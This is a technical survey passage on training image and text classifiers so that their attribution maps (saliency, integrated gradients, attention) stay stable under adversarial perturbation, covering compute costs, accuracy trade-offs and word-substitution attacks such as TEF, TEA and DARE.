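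A large learning rate has the opposite effect because it tends to enlarge the matrices that produce the attention scores, and larger scores make sharper weights. Scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while scores of 5 and 0 give 0.993 and 0.007. The training that stabilizes gradients therefore allows attention maps to change more.

The proof limits how far a map could change, but it doesn't show that an attack can change it that far. A softmax weight $a$ changes with its own score at the rate $a(1-a)$, which is largest at one half and close to zero for very sharp maps, so a sharp attention map can be harder to shift than an even one.

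To test whether the softmax was responsible, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced it with kernelised attention, which applies GELU to the query and key vectors and multiplies them without making the weights add up to 1. The table gives sensitivities for ViT-B/16 on ImageNette, again with the small learning rate first and then the large one.

| Attention map | Softmax | Kernelised |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.47 → 0.33 |
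| Average over layers | 0.03 → 0.11 | 0.09 → 0.09 |
| Rollout (traces attention through the layers) | 0.12 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.17 |
| Flow (traces it as a network flow) | 0.19 → 0.40 | 0.17 → 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 1.01 |

With softmax, the large learning rate made four of the five maps less stable and left the fifth unchanged. The penalty on gradient size had a similar effect, raising rollout's sensitivity from 0.12 to 0.30. Only adversarial training slightly lowered sensitivity on four of the five maps, and it produced almost perfectly even attention weights.

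With kernelised attention, the large learning rate made three maps more stable, which supports the entropy argument. But kernelised attention still isn't a good defence, because even then only the flow map was more stable than in the ordinary softmax network, and an attack turned the map that uses gradients by about 60 degrees.

The softmax network's attention maps were stable because they barely distinguished one part of the image from another. Their average entropy was 5.26 out of a possible 5.27, which means attention was spread almost evenly over the image.

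Other results complicate the explanation. Kernelised attention helped only with GELU. With ReLU, softplus and two other functions, sharper attention still went with higher sensitivity, and Mehrpanah and colleagues have no explanation for why functions as similar as softplus and GELU behave so differently. They conclude that removing the normalisation is necessary but not sufficient. Their CIFAR-10 results cast doubt on whether it is necessary, because the large learning rate lowered the sensitivity of three of the five maps with the softmax still in place. For the last layer, sensitivity fell from 0.91 to 0.00, but a value of 0.00 could mean that the map hardly depends on the image, so it may not be any more useful to a reader.

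### Methods that hide parts of the image

Occlusion covers one part of an image at a time and records how far the class score falls. LIME and KernelSHAP hide many random combinations of parts and fit a simple linear model to the resulting scores. No one appears to have published a test of whether RAR, ART, FAR's methods or R2ET make any of these three more stable. Wang and colleagues left such methods out because earlier attacks had not focused on them. ART's GradSHAP result is not such a test, because GradSHAP uses gradients and KernelSHAP doesn't.

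The closest evidence comes from *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023), which derives upper bounds on how far removal-based attribution maps can change when the input or the model changes. In its experiments, limiting how fast the model's output can change with its input (improving its Lipschitz regularity) made the maps more robust.

For occlusion, the reason is short enough to derive. Let $x_{\setminus i}$ be the image with part $i$ covered, so that the part's score is $O_i(x) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$, and suppose the output changes at a rate of at most $K$. Then

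$$|O_i(x+\delta)-O_i(x)| \le |f(x+\delta)-f(x)| + |f((x+\delta)_{\setminus i})-f(x_{\setminus i})| \le 2K\|\delta\|$$

Occlusion scores can remain stable even where the gradient changes sharply. In the sine example, the slope never exceeds 1.5, so an occlusion score can change by at most three times the size of the perturbation, even where the gradient falls by two thirds.

This suggests that adversarial training, which keeps outputs steady, could protect occlusion better than a loss on the direction or ranking of gradients would. But $K$ must also hold for the covered images. LIME and KernelSHAP depend on many copies of the image with large parts missing, and the training methods described here never attack such copies. A perturbation that doesn't change the complete image's score could still change the scores of those copies, and therefore the map.

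## What does it cost in computation and accuracy?

Attribution-robust training takes the most computation when it penalises integrated gradients (IG), because every attack step must compute many gradients and differentiate each of them again. By a rough count, RAR needs more than 20 times as much computation per weight update as adversarial training, and ART needs one and a half to two times as much. Attribution-robust training usually loses about as much clean accuracy as adversarial training does. RAR's clean accuracy was within two points of adversarial training's in the original experiments, and ART's was mostly slightly higher than adversarial training's, but AAT and AdvAAT were much less accurate on CIFAR-10.

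### Counting the passes

An ordinary training step takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the weights. Adversarial training with $a$ attack steps takes one forward and one backward pass for each attack step and another pair for the weight update, so it needs $a+1$ times as many passes. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), training on CIFAR-10 took almost twice as long with ten PGD steps as with five, which roughly matches the expected ratio of 11/6, or about 1.8.

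An IG penalty needs a gradient at each of $m$ points on the line from the clean image to the perturbed one. Each gradient costs one unit, and differentiating it costs roughly another. If the attack uses $m_a$ points and the weight update uses $m_g$, the total is about

$$2\,a\,m_a + 2\,m_g$$

For example, with seven attack steps and ten points throughout, the attack takes 2 × 7 × 10 = 140 units of computation and the weight update takes 20, for a total of 160. Adversarial training with seven steps takes 8 units.

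The table applies the same count to the settings that Chen and colleagues used for RAR. The last two columns are estimates.

| Dataset | Attack steps | Points in attack | Points in weight update | Adversarial training | IG-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 10 | 50 | 41 units | 900 units |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20 | 10 | 50 | 21 units | 500 units |
| Traffic signs | 7 | 5 | 50 | 8 units | 170 units |
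| Flower | 7 | 5 | 50 | 8 units | 170 units |

On MNIST, Chen and colleagues also trained the robust networks for 100,000 updates and the ordinary one for 25,000. The whole IG-NORM run therefore took about 3,600 times as much computation as ordinary training.

They found that the attack took most of the training time, so they used fewer points there. Using 50 points in the attack as well would raise the Flower total from 170 units to 800. With fewer attack points, the weight update accounts for more than half of the work on Flower and traffic signs, but it might be possible to reduce that too. On MNIST, using 20 points in the weight update instead of 50 lowered the top-100 intersection only slightly, from 71.4% to 70.8%. Using 20 points in the weight update on Flower would lower the total to 110 units, though the published comparison covers only MNIST.

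The count measures computation rather than training time, because attack steps must run one after another, while a graphics card with enough memory can process the points on a line together. In the Karlsruhe experiments, penalised training took only about six times as long per epoch as adversarial training, despite using 200 attack steps instead of seven. The RAR and ART papers don't report training times, although Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on several graphics cards in parallel and mention that RAR needed "extensive computing power".

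### Memory

The software keeps each layer's activations from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. To differentiate a gradient, it must also record the backward pass and keep both the activations and that record until the second differentiation has used them.

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports measurements for ViT-B, a vision transformer, on ImageNet. One epoch of ordinary training took 2.6 hours and 33.7 GB of memory on a single A100 graphics card. CGC, a method that uses second-order gradients, took 5.4 hours and 64.2 GB. The paper's own method, which avoids second-order gradients by searching over regions of the image, also took 5.4 hours but needed only 38.9 GB.

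IG multiplies the memory needed, since processing 50 points together for a batch of 64 traffic signs means keeping records for 3,200 images. A program can save memory by handling the points one at a time, but this requires more computation. The derivative of RAR's 1-norm depends on the sign of each pixel's total attribution, so the program would first add up the gradients without keeping records, note the signs of the totals, and then recompute and differentiate each gradient separately. Each point would then take about three units of computation instead of two.

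Applying the penalty less often would save time. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* applies its penalty once every 20 updates and reports that this works as well as applying it every time. On Flower, the same schedule would reduce IG-NORM's average time per update to (170 + 19)/20, or about 9.5 units, close to that of adversarial training. But that paper's penalty differs from RAR's, and 19 consecutive ordinary updates might undo much of the stability gained from one penalised update.

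### Cheaper methods

ART's attack has three steps and doesn't use IG. Each evaluation of its alignment loss needs two input gradients, one for the true class and one for the strongest wrong class. Computing and differentiating both gradients takes about four units, so the attack takes 12. The weight update takes another four for the alignment loss and one for the cross-entropy, which uses a separate forward pass with ReLU. The total is 17 units, compared with 11 for the ten-step adversarial training that Singh and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 and 8 for the seven-step version on their other datasets.

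Sarkar and colleagues report that their two regularisers add at most 20–25% to RAR's training time. Their weight update uses three IG maps where RAR's uses one: the true class on the clean image, the true class on the perturbed image, and the runner-up class on the perturbed image. On MNIST, this raises the count by 22%, from 900 to 1,100 units. On Flower, the count would more than double, from 170 to 370, so the reported limit is plausible there only if the extra points run largely in parallel.

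Methods that use random perturbations don't need an attack. Joo and colleagues compare the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at one random neighbour, which takes four units, plus up to one for the classification loss. This total matches their measured training time on ImageNet-100, which is about five times that of ordinary training.

Curvature penalties can also work without a search, but training directly on the Hessian would require third derivatives, because the Hessian already contains second derivatives. R2ET avoids this by estimating the curvature from the difference between two gradients, so it adds only two backward passes per update.

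SSR, the curvature penalty from Wang and colleagues, uses a Hessian formula containing the gradient of every class score. Computing these gradients directly takes ten backward passes for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Wang and colleagues describe SSR as more efficient than adversarial training, but their experiments used 30 attack steps for adversarial training. SSR might have no advantage over adversarial training with the seven or ten steps common in the other papers.

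Mehrpanah and colleagues found that explicitly penalizing the input gradient made training roughly four times slower. Their alternative, a large learning rate, adds no computation per update.

All this extra computation happens during training. The finished network takes no longer to run, as Sarkar and colleagues point out. SmoothGrad, by contrast, needs no special training but computes many gradients for every explanation.

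### Clean accuracy in the original papers

The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images, in the same setups as the earlier tables.

| Dataset | Setup | Ordinary | Adversarial | Attribution-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | RAR | 99.2% | 98.4% | IG-NORM 98.7%; IG-SUM-NORM 98.3%; CACR + WACR 98.4% |
| MNIST | FAR | 99.4% | 98.9% | ART 98.7%; AAT 98.4%; AdvAAT 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | RAR | 90.9% | 85.7% | IG-NORM 85.1%; IG-SUM-NORM 85.4%; CACR + WACR 85.5% |
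| Fashion-MNIST | FAR | 91.5% | 87.1% | ART 90.2%; AAT 89.8%; AdvAAT 86.7% |
| Traffic signs | RAR | 98.6% | 97.6% | IG-NORM 97.0%; IG-SUM-NORM 95.7%; CACR + WACR 97.6% |
| Traffic signs | FAR | 98.5% | 94.9% | AAT 95.6%; AdvAAT 91.7% |
| Traffic signs | ART | 99.4% | 98.4% | ART 98.5%; CACR + WACR 98.4% |
| Flower | RAR | 86.8% | 83.8% | IG-NORM 85.3%; IG-SUM-NORM 82.4%; CACR + WACR 83.1% |
| Flower | ART | 93.9% | 92.6% | ART 93.2%; CACR + WACR 90.3% |
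| CIFAR-10 | ART | 95.3% | 87.3% | ART 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | FAR | 89.9% | 80.3% | AAT 73.7%; AdvAAT 72.2% |
| SVHN | ART | 95.7% | 92.8% | ART 95.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | FAR | 89.1% | 80.0% | ART 82.3%; AAT 88.4%; AdvAAT 80.2% |

Chen and colleagues describe RAR's loss of accuracy as very small, which is fair for MNIST but less so for Fashion-MNIST, where both versions lose more than five points. On traffic signs, IG-SUM-NORM loses only 2.9 points, but its error rate is 4.3%, three times the ordinary network's 1.4%. The differences on Flower are less certain because the test set has only 136 images. IG-SUM-NORM's loss of 4.4 points there is six images, and it classifies two fewer images correctly than the adversarially trained network.

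Sarkar and colleagues' method is slightly more accurate than IG-SUM-NORM on all four datasets in the RAR setup. With the larger network on Flower, it gives much more stable maps than ART but is 2.9 points less accurate, so the added stability may have reduced its accuracy there.

AAT's effect on accuracy varies the most. It lost 16.2 points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.7 on Restricted ImageNet, even though it computes the classification loss on clean images both times. Ivankay and colleagues gave the penalty more weight on CIFAR-10 (2.0 against 1.5) and allowed perturbations three times as large. Either difference could have contributed to the larger drop, but the experiments don't separate their effects.

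AdvAAT was less accurate than adversarial training on every dataset except Restricted ImageNet. Ivankay and colleagues list an "adversarial ratio" of 0.7 for adversarial training, which probably means that 30% of its training images were unaltered. This may have given it an advantage.

Curvature penalties can also reduce accuracy. Chen, Guo and colleagues measured clean performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. They considered a penalty on an estimated Hessian less useful in practice because its AUC was 4.6% lower than R2ET-mm's in one comparison and 3.9% lower in another. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) retrained an existing network on Bank, the table of customer records, with either SSR or an exact Hessian penalty. Neither method could preserve both the network's original feature rankings and its AUC.

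### How the penalty weight trades accuracy for stability

A made-up model with one weight $w$ shows why a larger $\lambda$ eventually stops being worthwhile. Suppose the classification loss is $(w-1)^2$ and the map penalty is $w^2$. Training minimises

$$(w-1)^2 + \lambda w^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.25 and raises the classification loss from 0 to 0.25. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the penalty by only 0.14 but raises the classification loss by another 0.19.

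Real networks show a similar pattern. ART's stability gain levelled off at high weights while clean accuracy fell. Ivankay and colleagues found that the gain for AAT and AdvAAT on Fashion-MNIST levelled off once $\lambda$ passed 1.

Each row of the accuracy table therefore shows one point on a trade-off curve between accuracy and stability, and researchers chose their points differently. Chen and colleagues picked the weight that gave the most stable maps, regardless of its effect on accuracy. A smaller weight might have kept more accuracy with only slightly less stability. Comparing methods at equal accuracy would be fairer, but it would require training each one at several weights, which takes a lot of computation for RAR.

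### Why ART often keeps more accuracy than adversarial training

ART has higher clean accuracy than adversarial training in six of their seven comparisons in the table. Its largest lead there is 3.1 points, on Fashion-MNIST. On the bird photographs of CUB-200, a ResNet-50 reached 81.1% with ordinary training, 77.5% with ART and 70.3% with adversarial training. A VGG network did slightly better with ART than with ordinary training (74.5% against 72.9%).

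The most likely reason is the choice of attacked images. Training on the images that raise the classification loss most can move the decision boundary and cause mistakes on clean images. ART's attack targets gradient alignment instead, which may leave the images fairly easy to classify.

Singh and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 support this explanation. All five objectives they compared, including ART's, kept clean accuracy between 89.2% and 91.7%, above the 87.3% for adversarial training. Changing ART's attack to also raise the classification loss improved robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy from 89.8% to 85.3%. ART therefore seems to trade robust predictions for higher clean accuracy.

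However, leaving the classification loss out of the attack doesn't always preserve accuracy. IG-NORM also leaves it out, but was less accurate than adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST and traffic signs. AAT was less accurate than adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

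## Has it been shown to work beyond small image classifiers?

The best evidence outside image classification comes from biomedical text. In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) adapted FAR to language models and got much more stable attribution maps on two datasets. R2ET also has results on tabular data and brain networks. No one appears to have published a test of attribution-robust training on full ImageNet, medical images or generative language models in which the maps were deliberately attacked.

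### Why text has no pixel budget

Small changes are harder to define for text than for images, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can go from 100 to 101. A text classifier first turns each word into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. Saliency maps and IG score each of these numbers, and adding up the scores gives one attribution per word. An attacker could in theory shift the embeddings slightly, but the shifted vectors would rarely match real words, so nobody could type the text that produces them. Counting changed letters doesn't reliably measure how small a change is either, because words with similar spellings can have unrelated meanings.

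Attackers therefore replace whole words with similar ones, and the perturbation budget becomes a limit on the share of words replaced. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) introduces one such attack, TextExplanationFooler (TEF). TEF blanks out each word in turn and ranks the words by how much this changes the map. Starting with the top-ranked word, it looks up 15 possible synonyms for each word and discards those with a different part of speech. From the rest, it picks the synonym that changes the map most while keeping the predicted class the same. TEF needs only the classifier's predictions and maps, not its gradients.

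The TEF attack was tested against saliency maps, integrated gradients (IG) and attention weights on five datasets of news articles and reviews. The six types of classifier included the pretrained transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. TEF changed the maps much more than random synonyms did for every dataset, model and attribution method. No architecture had clearly more robust saliency or IG maps than the others. Attention weights were more stable in the transformers than in an older recurrent network, although BERT's later layers were more fragile than its earlier ones.

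Ivankay and colleagues also compiled lists of the replacements that TEF made most often. Applying a list to new texts made the maps less stable and required no access to the classifier. But the synonyms were crude. For example, the most common replacement for "movie" was "cinematographic", which a reader would notice in almost any sentence.

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a similar attack that could replace up to half of the words in a news article or film review.

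### Measuring how far the text moved

A limit on the number of replaced words doesn't distinguish a good synonym from a bad one. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, therefore divide the change in the map by the change in meaning:

$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde s}\;\frac{d\big[A(\tilde s),\,A(s)\big]}{d_s(\tilde s,\, s)}$$

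Here $A$ is the map, $d$ is the distance between two maps, and $d_s$ is the distance between two texts. A high $k$ means that a slight change in meaning can greatly alter the map. One way they measure $d_s$ is to turn both texts into vectors with a sentence encoder, a network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. They also measure how much less likely a language model finds the altered text, and count new grammatical errors.

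Their attack, TransformerExplanationAttack (TEA), gets its replacements from a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from their context. For the sentence "press the delete key", TEF replaced "press" with "newspaper", and the correlation between the two maps was 0.6. TEA used "hit" instead, and the correlation was −0.05. The value of $k$ was 1.1 for TEF's sentence and 30 for TEA's.

Across most combinations of dataset, model and attribution method, TEA's estimates of $k$ were 30% to 50% higher than TEF's when a sentence encoder measured the distance. A defence tested only against TEF could therefore look more robust than it is. Both attack papers left defences to later work.

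### FAR for biomedical text

The DARE attack adapts TEA to medical vocabulary by using a masked language model suited to each dataset. On intensive-care discharge summaries, for example, DistilBERT's top five predictions included the hidden word 58% of the time, compared with 87% for a model trained on clinical notes.

The training objective is close to AdvAAT's, but it uses cosine distance between IG maps instead of the Pearson loss, and the attacked texts come from DARE's word search instead of gradient steps on pixels. The search could replace up to 5% of the words, with five candidates for each.

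Ivankay and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which used word replacements that raise the classification loss. They fine-tuned pretrained transformers with 108 to 149 million parameters on three datasets:

- 1,852 abstracts of cancer research, each with any number of ten labels
- 215,063 patient reviews of drugs, sorted into five levels of satisfaction
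- about 60,000 discharge summaries, labelled with diagnosis codes

The table gives the average cosine similarity between maps before and after an attack.

| Dataset | Training | Saliency | DeepLIFT | IG | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts | Ordinary | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Cancer abstracts | Adversarial | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Cancer abstracts | FAR | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
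| Drug reviews | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Drug reviews | Adversarial | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Drug reviews | FAR | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Discharge summaries | Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Discharge summaries | Adversarial | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

FAR produced the most stable maps in every setting tested. On drug reviews, it beat adversarial training by 0.37 for IG and by 0.41 for DeepLIFT, even though FAR's training never targeted DeepLIFT. It also made attention maps more stable. But in the vision transformers that Mehrpanah and colleagues studied, training that stabilized gradients often made attention maps less stable. The two studies used very different training methods and attacks, so it is hard to say why their attention results differ.

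In one drug review, replacing "happier" with "anything" changed the ordinary network's attribution map so much that its cosine similarity to the original was −0.32. The replacement found by the attack on the FAR network lowered the similarity only to 0.79.

The comparison favours FAR because training and testing used the same search, source of replacement words, limit on replaced words and measure of map distance. Ivankay and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack could do more damage. They also assume, without testing it, that the maps reflect what the classifier uses.

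Their ratio of map change to text change can also be misleading. On discharge summaries, adversarial training lowered the ratio for IG from 2.8 to 2.5, which counts as an improvement, but the maps were no more stable. Their average cosine similarity stayed at 0.00, and the ratio fell only because the attacked texts were slightly less similar to the originals, at 0.80 instead of 0.82.

A changed map may also be correct if the replacement changed the text's meaning. A masked language model generates words that fit the context but may not be synonyms of the original. In one published example, an attack on a review of a diabetes drug changed "blood sugar control" to "blood pressure control". An 8/255 change to a pixel is much less likely to change the meaning of an image.

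It is also unclear how they trained the FAR network for drug reviews. Their search formula weights the classification loss by $1-\gamma$ and the map distance by $\gamma$. They list $\gamma = 0$, which would make the search ignore the maps, but they call the method AAT, whose search is supposed to target only the maps.

### What FAR cost on text

On the cancer abstracts, accuracy fell from 95% with ordinary training to 92% with FAR. This understates the loss, because each abstract has ten yes-or-no labels and a classifier can score well by answering "no" most of the time. Precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, fell from 78% to 62%. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true labels found, fell from 0.82 to 0.73, compared with 0.78 for adversarial training.

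On drug reviews, adversarial training and FAR both raised accuracy from 90% to 92%. They also made predictions somewhat more robust, raising accuracy under attack from 61% with ordinary training to 67% with adversarial training and 65% with FAR. On the cancer abstracts, F1 under attack was about the same for all three methods, between 0.61 and 0.63.

Discharge summaries are the longest documents in these experiments and the hardest to check by hand. The experiments include an attack and a test of adversarial training on them, but no FAR results, and so no test of an attribution loss. Memory limits are a likely reason, since the classifier for these summaries reads up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), 32 times as many as the one for drug reviews.

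### Word importance and attention

Ivankay and colleagues describe their two training methods as the first for robust attributions in text, but Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, had already proposed a related method called FLAT. FLAT learns an importance score $\phi$ between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary. During training, each word stays in the text with a probability equal to its score, so the classifier learns to rely on high-scoring words. FLAT trains on original and attacked texts together and adds the penalty

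$$\gamma\sum_{i:\,x_i\ne x'_i}\big|\phi_{x_i}-\phi_{x'_i}\big|$$

where $x'_i$ is the replacement for word $x_i$. If "fantastic" has a score of 0.9 and "marvelous" 0.4, swapping one for the other adds a penalty of 0.5, weighted by $\gamma$. Training brings the two scores closer together.

Chen and Ji tested FLAT with four kinds of network, including BERT, on four datasets of reviews, news and questions. They report more robust predictions and more consistent explanations. A recurrent network's accuracy on film reviews was 84.4% with ordinary training, 84.8% with FLAT and 82.3% with adversarial training against the same attack.

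However, the attacks were designed to change predictions. An attack such as TEF, which looks for the replacement that changes the map most, would be a harder test. FLAT also gives a word the same importance in every sentence, whereas an IG map depends on the whole sentence. Keeping the scores of two synonyms close therefore doesn't guarantee that the IG map will stay the same when one replaces the other.

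*SEAT* (2022) trains a substitute for attention weights that is meant to stay stable while keeping predictions close to the original model's. The substitute was more stable than the alternatives, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method does not stabilize gradient-based maps.

### Generative language models

Recent work on larger language models tries to improve the attribution method without changing the model. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) add bounded noise to the embeddings and use the model's response to score the words. They tested this on six language models, but they used the noise to compute the map, not to attack it.

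*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) comes closer to a stability test, though it tests harmless variation rather than deliberate attacks. HETA combines curvature information with other signals to score each token's effect on the next one. On the language model Phi-3 medium, its scores changed less under small perturbations than those of the comparison methods. Its rankings also agreed better between active and passive versions of the same sentence.

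Extending FAR to such models would be difficult both because of their size and because they make a separate prediction for each token they generate. A classifier makes one prediction per text, but a 200-token answer involves 200 predictions, each with its own map. A penalty would have to cover all of these maps or a subset of them.

### Larger images

Researchers have tested these training methods on larger images mainly by using subsets of ImageNet. Joo and colleagues used 100 classes. Mehrpanah and colleagues used ten, trained their networks from scratch, and left full ImageNet and pretrained transformers for future work. Research on attacks has gone further, with eXIAA altering the attribution maps of a vision transformer on ImageNet in 2025.

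*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* reports training on full ImageNet, but for consistency when an image is flipped or rotated. The method searches for a small set of image regions that is enough to support the prediction. It then fine-tunes a pretrained network to select the matching regions, in the same order, after the image is transformed. On a 100-class subset, this raised the stability score of a ViT-B/16 from 0.14 to 0.27 and lowered its accuracy by 0.28 points. On full ImageNet, accuracy on transformed images rose by 0.55 points for a ResNet-50 and 0.33 points for a ConvNeXt-B, while clean accuracy fell by at most 0.30 points.

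The small loss of accuracy suggests that regularising attributions is practical for large pretrained networks, but it doesn't show that their maps would withstand an attack. Training can include flips directly because they are a known transformation, whereas an attacker can choose among an enormous number of pixel changes.

Doctoral research completed in 2024 used an objective called "cross entropy of attacks" to reduce the computation needed for training at scale. On image data, training with it was two to ten times faster than with earlier attribution penalties, and top-$k$ intersection was 3.5% to 6.2% higher. A tenfold speedup would reduce the estimated computation for RAR on Flower from 170 units per update to 17, about twice that of adversarial training. Mixing in ordinary training, using a one-step attack and computing IG more efficiently made training two to six times faster.

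The same research found that attribution-robust networks were 3.6% to 11.9% more accurate than ordinary ones on corrupted images, but no better at resisting spurious correlations. A network that recognises cows by the grass behind them could therefore still do so after this training, and its stable attribution map would highlight the grass.

### Medical images, tables and graphs

Medical imaging is one of the most common reasons researchers give for wanting stable maps. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of guidelines for the field, recommends testing explanations against adversarial attacks and, where possible, training with adversarial examples. Researchers who have trained networks this way mostly judged the maps by how they looked.

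*Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) found that adversarial training made saliency maps for skin lesion images sharper and focused them mainly on the lesion. Some maps still highlighted hairs or dark areas of the image, and the result depended heavily on the training budget. *Robust and Interpretable COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest X-ray Images using Adversarial Training* (2023) found that Grad-CAM maps agreed more closely with radiologists' markings after adversarial training, although ordinary training also kept them mostly within the infected areas. Neither result shows whether an attacker could move the highlighted region.

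Nearly all the evidence for tables and graphs comes from R2ET, which *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* also tested on several kinds of data and network. Of the paper's tests, the one on ADHD brain networks is the closest to a medical test.
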